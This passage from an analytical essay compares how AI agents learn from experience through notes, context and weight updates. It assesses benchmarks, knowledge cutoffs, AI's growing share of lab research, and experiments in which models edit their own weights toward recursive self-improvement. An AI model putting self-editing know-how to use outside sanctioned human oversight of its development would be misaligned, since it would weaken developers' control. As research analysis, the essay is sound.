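| Full history in context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% | 9.4% | $13.30 |
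| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Gemini 3 Flash with its full history and GPT-5.4 with a notepad earned the same reward, 8.0%, so they would have tied on an ordinary leaderboard. But Gemini started from a weaker position and gained more than twice as much from experience.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. Their data support this for ACE, and for the notepad with two of the three models. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 had the same gain as the full history at the same cost, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than the full history. The 95% margins are also wide, at 9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with its full history. They probably understate the uncertainty in the gain, because the researchers ran each system five times with memory but only once without it.

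Gains varied widely between tasks. Claude Code gained 65.1% on sales and 43.6% on the database, which together account for about three quarters of its average over all six tasks. The top system, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, learned almost nothing in poker, software repair or a task on the survival of patients with an invented disease. The software task uses bugs from two public Python projects. Models may already know that code from training, which would leave them less to learn.

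To separate retention from adaptation, the researchers looked at when gains occurred. A gain on the first problem after a change, such as the new database, must come from older experience that still applies. Gains on later problems can come from adapting to the change. ACE and the full history, both with GPT-5.4, gained almost nothing from retention. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained the most from retention, although it adapted more slowly.

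The failures that Asawa describes fit this division. In the sales task, an agent decided that its forecast had been too high and lowered it. It then decided that the new forecast was too low and went back to the original, having lost the lesson of its first attempt. If the two forecasts were 100 and 60 chairs, for example, it should have tried a number in between. In the disease task, an agent with a notepad had the relevant definitions available but dismissed them because it wrongly thought they belonged to another study.

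The longest sequence has 120 problems, so the full history rarely becomes as unwieldy as it might after months of work. Asawa expects this simple method to do worse on longer tasks. The benchmark allows any way of learning, but the researchers haven't yet tested systems that update their weights.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* applies eight methods, some of which update the model's weights, to the small open model Qwen3-8B, mostly in stages of about 500 training examples. GEPA and ACE change only the text in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT train on worked examples. GRPO and SDPO are forms of reinforcement learning, and SDPO trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones. Cartridges compress text into a trained cache, and in-place test-time training compresses it into fast weights.

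| Kind of change | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects | SDFT, SDPO | GEPA and ACE lost earlier gains |
| Changed facts | GRPO; GEPA learned the most but lost other facts | SDFT, SDPO |
| Weak signal in noisy data | SDFT, SDPO, Cartridges | GRPO, GEPA, ACE |
| Chains of actions in a web application | ACE, ordinary fine-tuning | The study did not compare the other methods |

In the test on new subjects, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40 points, but nearly all of this gain disappeared during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above the starting score on all three subjects. GEPA tunes the prompt, and tuning it for biology replaces advice that the model needs for finance. SDFT uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher, so training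 also reinforces what the student could already do. Some of the forgetting may be superficial, because each subject required its own answer format and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero.

The same pull from the teacher is a disadvantage when a fact changes. Suppose the model, asked for a city's current mayor, names the former one with a probability of 0.9. A teacher that still gives the old answer a high probability trains the student away from the new one. GRPO has no such teacher and rewards only the correct name.

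The test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with stable facts that no method trained on. SDFT's score on the stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24, but its score on the stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. On the changed facts, GRPO scored 1.6 points above the untrained model on average and 6.2 points above it at best.

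These differences are small. Each stage tested only 50 changed facts, so 6.2 points is about three facts. GRPO samples eight answers to each question and has nothing to reward if all eight are wrong. If the model has a 1% chance of giving the new answer, that happens 92% of the time. GRPO's gains may therefore have come from facts that the model could partly guess. GEPA had an advantage because its search chose prompts by their scores on the validation set of changed facts.

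A cleaned version of the test, reported in the paper's appendix, weakens the main finding further. The researchers removed edits that changed only wording or formatting and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT and SDPO then kept the stable facts almost perfectly, so the damage SDFT had seemed to do to those facts probably came from poor data and strict scoring. Most methods, including SDFT, still learned almost none of the changed facts. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

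The test on noisy data had the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predict whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. If a report's wording raises the true chance of a rise to 55%, the price will still fall 45% of the time, and GRPO will then reward the worse reading of the report. This may be why GRPO lost accuracy on both past and future years. SDFT's accuracy stayed at about 50% on past years and rose to 62% on future years.

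That climb is weak evidence of learning. By the end, 2020 was the only future year left, and it had 50 test reports. A score of 62% means 31 correct answers, and random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. With eight methods in the comparison, one such result would not be surprising. A model that always answered "up" could also have scored well if most of those shares rose.

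The web application test is closest to an agent's normal work, since each step depends on what the agent did before. In a mail program, for example, the agent creates a label, renames it, and applies the renamed label to a message. On chains of three steps, an ACE playbook raised the success of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's success from zero to 40.0%, but only to 6.7% on chains of ten. These figures don't show which method is better, because the models differ in size and the smaller one trained on successful runs by a stronger agent, so it was imitating that agent more than learning from its own work.

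### Where the results agree and conflict

ACE did poorly in two of these comparisons. With GPT-5.4 it gained less than half as much as the full history did, and in the tests with Qwen3-8B its improvements disappeared when the subject changed. But it helped in the web application, as it had in Zhang and colleagues' simulated apps. In both cases the agent kept working in one set of applications, so a list of procedures stayed useful. The gains from notes in *Learning on the Job* also came from repeated tasks. When the subject changes, old advice takes up space and may mislead the model.

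The evidence on SDFT conflicts more directly. It was the most stable method over three subjects, but it collapsed in *HERD* (2026), which tested learning over 25 stages. The paper attributes the collapse partly to leakage, in which the student's answers refer to an example that only the teacher can see. This fault could easily build up over 25 stages but go unnoticed over three. In the same test, ACE, which stores lessons as text, added 15,410 tokens to every prompt, while SDFT and most other methods that update weights added none.

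Weight updates clearly beat examples in the context in CLaaS, whereas keeping the history in context did best in Continual Learning Bench. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Continual Learning Bench didn't test weight updates. The models were also very different. CLaaS used Qwen3-8B, while Continual Learning Bench used frontier models, which learn much better from a long context.

What the agent had to learn probably matters as much as the model, as in the earlier contrast between CLaaS and the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues. The database task in Continual Learning Bench mostly requires facts that an agent can copy from its context. SDFT's success with new subjects and the result in CLaaS both came on tasks where the model had to change how it responds.

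The case for weight updates is much weaker for changed facts. Even on the cleaned Wikipedia test, the best weight-update method gained about five points, and a search engine could have supplied most of those facts directly. No experiment here compares notes with weight updates on a frontier model, using the same sequence of tasks and a reset run for each. CLaaS is good evidence that training can teach a small model behavior that examples don't, but it doesn't yet show that the same holds for a model that learns well from its context.

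## Does self-improvement need learning in the weights?

The choice between notes and weight updates matters a lot for an AI system that does AI research, because such a system helps build its own successor. If each version helps build a better one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The weights change in this process even if no model learns while in use, since each new model gets new weights from its training run. But agents that can't store experience in their weights between training runs may be too slow or too limited to keep the process going.

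### What a research agent doesn't know

In early November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could directly read and edit the weights of small neural networks, an ability they called weight-space programming. Several other groups published papers on it the same month. Claude Fable 5.2 came out that month too, but its knowledge cutoff was in June, so its weights almost certainly contain nothing about this work.

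An agent running on Fable 5.2 might also test the wrong models. Suppose someone asks it whether language models can write the weights of a working network, and it tries the best models it remembers. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a three-day replication at the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked several models for a network that plays the video game Breakout. The network by Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, scored 1. The one by Opus 5, from July 2026, scored about 31, and three networks by Astra, from September, scored 514, 550 and 307. Two months after language models became able to do this, an agent that remembered only models from before June would probably still conclude that they can't.

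A new method can look better than it is when researchers compare it with a weak baseline, the existing method used for comparison. The MIT team compared Astra's score of 517 with 25 for a network trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Goworek and colleagues point out that a 2024 study reports about 679 for well-tuned PPO on the same game, although it may have calculated scores differently. People chose this baseline, so a training cutoff wasn't to blame, but an agent that knows only older training methods could easily make the same mistake.

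The agent's weights also don't contain what its laboratory found last week. If researchers there have just learned that a training-data filter makes models worse, the agent may propose the same filter and waste a week of computing on it. The harness can prevent this by loading the laboratory's recent results, but only if someone has written them down and the agent reads the right ones.

Supplying the missing information in context can work well. Opus 5.5 and Astra wrote most of the code for the Turing Institute's replication, which began the day after the MIT post appeared. Opus 5.5 has a June cutoff, so it could know about the MIT results only from its context. However, people chose the questions, and nobody has independently reviewed the code.

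Tests of research ability can fail to show how a knowledge cutoff limits a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. But CORE-Bench gives the model each paper's code and data, so the model never has to find out which methods are current.

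### How long a discovery takes to reach the weights

An agent's discovery can improve its successor without being in the agent's own weights. If the agent finds a better way to filter data, engineers can add the filter to the training code, and the next model benefits even if its training data never mentions the filter. Putting the discovery in the agent's weights as well would make the agent familiar with it, which might help it choose the next experiment.

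If a laboratory includes its agents' findings in its training data, each finding reaches the weights with the first release whose data includes it. If releases come every T months and the data ends g months before each release, the average wait is T/2 + g months and the longest is T + g. The table uses g = 3, as for Opus 5.5.

The wait matters more if findings speed up later research. Suppose each month's work produces lessons that would make research 5% faster, but only once they are in the weights. Each release then multiplies research speed by 1 + 0.05T. The last column shows what would happen if every lesson were available immediately through notes.

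| | Release every 2 months | Release every 8 months | Perfect notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 4 months | 7 months | None |
| Longest wait | 5 months | 11 months | None |
| Research speed after two years, at 5% a month | 3.1 times | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| Research speed after two years, at 20% a month | 57 times | 18 times | 122 times |

The rates are invented, and the speeds leave out the three-month gap, which would slow both release schedules. As with compound interest, how often the lessons are added makes little difference when growth is slow but a large difference when it is fast.

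Real notes would fall somewhere between these cases. If they carried 80% of lessons immediately and the rest waited for a release, the average wait would be 0.8 months with frequent releases and 1.4 months with infrequent ones. But the remaining 20% might be the most important, since it would include the skills that nobody can write down.

Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic's share prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. Overlap shortens the wait for new knowledge if a finding that comes too late for one model can still go into another. But some releases keep the previous cutoff, so the wait can be longer than the time between releases.

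### The case for learning in the weights

Dwarkesh Patel argues in detail for weight updates in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He says models have improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether they have ordered the right item or filed a tax return. He thinks this is because developers can copy a code repository and let a thousand agents attempt the same task, whereas Amazon would block a thousand bots going through the same checkout.

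Developers can build copies of such websites, and Patel expects AI to get good at building them. But nobody can copy an election, a court case or a new company. Their results may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can repeat them with one action changed to see what mattered. Patel estimates that models in training are about a million times less efficient than people at learning from examples, so they would learn very little from a few real cases.

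He then argues that these lessons must go into the weights. A KV cache that held every user's experience would grow too large, and he thinks that compressing experience helps a learner generalize from it. He also considers it wasteful that 30–50% of a lab's compute goes to serving models without improving them, since real use reveals their mistakes. This complaint doesn't apply to Cursor, which already trains its Composer model on how people use it.

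If experience is scarce, a model has to learn a lot from each example, and current models do this much better in context than by training. With current methods, scarce experience is therefore a reason to use notes first and update the weights later. Patel's point about size is a stronger argument for learning in the weights, because an agent with years of experience would eventually have too many notes to use well.

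His argument also applies less to AI research than to politics or business, because an agent can repeat a small training run many times and change one setting each time. It can't do that with a run that costs many millions of dollars, so predicting what will work at full scale may be the research skill that most depends on scarce experience.

Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle to general intelligence.

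Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik made a related argument in March 2026, based partly on how children learn. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* summarizes their paper. They object that a deployed model depends on engineers to collect data, design its training and rebuild it when conditions change. They want a system that does this for itself, with three parts:

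- System A learns by observing and predicting, as language models do in pretraining.
- System B learns by acting and seeing the results, as in reinforcement learning.
- System M decides what to pay attention to and which kind of learning to use.

An agent would update A and B throughout its life while M stayed fixed. A separate process would improve M over millions of simulated lives, favoring agents that learn quickly in unpredictable environments. This requires fast simulators with realistic physics and social behavior, which Patel argues developers can't build for many important jobs.

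Research agents may also take over some of System M's work from outside the model. They can already help choose data and adjust training. If they become good enough at this, a laboratory could use them to replace much of the human work that Dupoux, LeCun and Malik object to, even with each deployed model's weights still fixed.

### The case for fixed weights

Patel also explains the opposing view. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so inefficient training may not matter if the finished model learns quickly within each session. Employers often say that new staff need six months to become productive. If a model could take in that much experience through its context, it might not need to learn in its weights. Amodei argued similarly when he compared reading a codebase to an employee's first six months.

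Transformer quotes two other writers on this side. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that larger systems will eventually seem to learn just as people do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims only that language models would have a "transformational impact" even if they never learned continually. His claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require fixed models to match everything that people can learn.

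Lambert's view requires skills from training to carry over to very different jobs. Patel doubts this because Amodei has suggested that models may do worse on contexts longer than the ones they trained on. If models can't extend their skills from short tasks to long ones, Patel argues, they are unlikely to go from office tasks to building a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Training on longer texts may solve the length problem, as Astra's results suggest, but developers can't create thousands of repeatable companies to train models on.

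Sholto Douglas's prediction that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026 looks too optimistic so far. If "solved" means that a widely used model learns from each user's experience in its weights without losing other abilities, no evidence published up to November shows this. Even Composer learns only from its users as a group. If learning through notes and context also counts, Douglas was partly right, since agents now improve with experience on some kinds of work. But even the top system in Continual Learning Bench learned almost nothing on several tasks.

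### How much AI research Claude does

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean level 4 on a scale developed by Epoch AI, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from 0, where AI does none of the work, to 5, where AI does it with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that level 5 would require AI to identify a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without help.

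Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It grouped the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

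Even if the ratings are right, a rise of one level in the average could explain the whole increase from 1% to 26%, so the increase doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. Suppose the tasks' levels in August followed a bell curve with an average of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 27% of tasks would then be at level 4 or above and 92% at level 3 or above, which is close to Anthropic's figures. If the average in February was one level lower, with the same spread, only about 0.5% of tasks would have reached level 4.

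Raj doesn't mention any learning in the weights during use. Anthropic released several new models between February and August, including Opus 5 in July, each with newly trained weights. Better models, better harnesses and staff who delegated more could together explain the increase. Unless Anthropic was using some form of online learning without saying so, the figures show that AI can take over a growing share of research with weights that change only between versions. They don't show whether AI could take over the remaining work in the same way.

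Research doesn't necessarily get faster when AI does a larger share of the work. If Claude completes a task but a person takes as long to check it as they would have taken to do it, the pace stays the same. Experiments also have to wait for computing time, however quickly an agent can write the code.

Anthropic's amended prospectus addresses speed more directly. Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes its warning that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic has not found that any current model meets the definition, though it is still evaluating the data. The company also says it has sometimes been slow to notice faster progress.

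Companies have a legal reason to list anything that might go wrong in a prospectus, so a warning there that something may happen soon is weak evidence that it will. But investors can sue over false statements, so Anthropic probably didn't invent the concern. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an earlier post on the original filing, Mowshowitz interprets recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan. However, according to UA.News, Anthropic says it doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new models without meaningful human oversight.

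### Models that edit weights

Astra's editing of weights seems at first to offer a way around the wait for a training run. In the MIT experiment that received the most attention, Astra tried to improve the math of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that often repeated its reasoning until it ran out of space. Astra had access to the weights and could test edits on practice problems. It found a direction u, a particular combination of numbers in the outputs of two layers, that was associated with the repetition. It then removed this direction from a table of weights W in each layer. The general form of such an edit is

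W′ = W − αuuᵀW

where u has length 1 and α is how much of the direction to remove. If the layer would have output (3, 4), u is (1, 0) and α is 1, the edited layer outputs (0, 4).

The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) reports that it raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. Astra had no significant success with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself and made ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra. The edit therefore mostly let Qwen finish its answers and use abilities it already had. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

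Networks that Astra writes from scratch also have a limited range. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra's Breakout network used only 815 of 20,486 available weights and worked like an ordinary program. Two models translated it into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra's networks for recognizing handwritten digits, a task with no simple set of rules, averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82%, and ordinary training gave 97%.

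In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026), networks written by the best model solved 56% of episodes on held-out levels of unpublished games, while Python programs written by the four strongest models solved 97–100%. A single PPO training step removed most of the networks' success. This is a serious drawback for self-improvement, because a developer couldn't easily train such a network further.

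In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can edit its own weights. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, received a list of its weight tables, picked one or two, read some of their values and proposed a change. A fixed program tested each change on practice questions and kept it if the model answered more of them correctly. The edited model then proposed the next change. A comparison run used random changes instead of the model's proposals.

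In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave the much larger Qwen3.8-27B better tools for examining its weights and its right and wrong answers. In each of five generations, the model wrote eight candidate edits, and the researchers kept the one that most improved its score on a hidden set of 500 problems. The table shows the best results from both studies, including the random comparison.

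| Editor | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, best result overall | GSM8K, grade-school math | 11.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, best result overall | MATH-500 | 7.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, weights listed in random order | GSM8K | 12.5% | 31.9% |
| Random changes, same procedure | GSM8K | 12.5% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Held-out math problems | 76.30% | 77.75% |

The small model's best results are impressive but not typical. In runs that Ling and colleagues chose in advance for testing, the average gain was 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500. The model also seemed to understand little of what it was doing. When the list was in layer order, 62% of its valid edits were to the first layer. It described its best edit from the original weights as undoing a multiplication by −1.979, but the edit multiplied by that number again. On MATH-500, its edits did beat random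 changes, which produced no improvement in the same number of attempts.

Recursive self-improvement would require the edited model to become a better editor. Ling and colleagues tested this by comparing the edited model with an editor that kept its original weights while only the problem-solving copy changed. On average, the two did about equally well, so the improvement in math brought no clear improvement in editing.

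Zhang and Li's larger model started from a healthy state, so its gain is less likely to come from repairing a fault. But that gain, 1.45 points on 500 test problems, is about seven more correct answers. Scores on the hidden set used to choose edits are less reliable, because picking the best of eight candidates favors lucky ones. If each candidate's score had a typical random error of half a point, the best of eight useless edits would appear to gain about 0.7 points. The accepted edits appeared to gain 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points, and the fifth generation brought no gain.

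*WeightBench* (2026), which tests models on reading, repairing and writing weights, concludes that they still can't repair faults precisely enough to avoid causing damage elsewhere. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), an audit of a different model, found that the model relied mostly on local arithmetic and prior knowledge to read small networks. These weaknesses may shrink as models improve. Goworek and colleagues note that using a frontier model to write a small network may cost more than training the network normally, which they think would undermine the hope of using weight editing for recursive self-improvement.

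None of these experiments tests whether a model can store new knowledge in its weights and use it later. The self-editing models searched for changes that raised a math score. To keep a new research result for later use, an agent would still do better to write it in a note than to store it in its weights.

### Results that could settle the disagreement

Both sides accept that developers will keep training new models. They disagree about what an agent can learn between releases, and about whether training on repeatable tasks prepares it for work that happens only once.

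| Question | Result that would favor weight updates | Result that would favor fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does repeatable practice prepare models for one-time jobs? | More simulated practice stops helping with real jobs that last months | Models keep improving at those jobs without training on them |
| Can notes hold months of experience? | A frontier model with weight updates learns more than the same model with notes | The two learn about equally well |
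| Does research need new weights between releases? | Agents stop improving when their model stays the same, and resume when its weights learn from their work | Agents keep improving with the same model and growing notes |

A fair test of the first question would need many jobs whose outcomes nobody knew when the model was trained, since one company could succeed by luck. A developer could start with cheaper jobs that last a few weeks, but Patel could reasonably object that these are still too close to ordinary office tasks.

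Answering the second question requires a series of related tasks long enough for notes to become hard to manage, with a reset run for comparison. A shorter series would favor notes, because the problem Patel describes would not have had time to appear.

A laboratory could study the third question by running three groups of its own agents for eight months. The first group would keep the same model and accumulate notes. The second would start with the same model and also accumulate notes, but its model's weights would learn from the group's work. The third would receive each new release. If the second group did better than the first but no better than the third, learning in the weights would help, but ordinary releases every few months would be enough.
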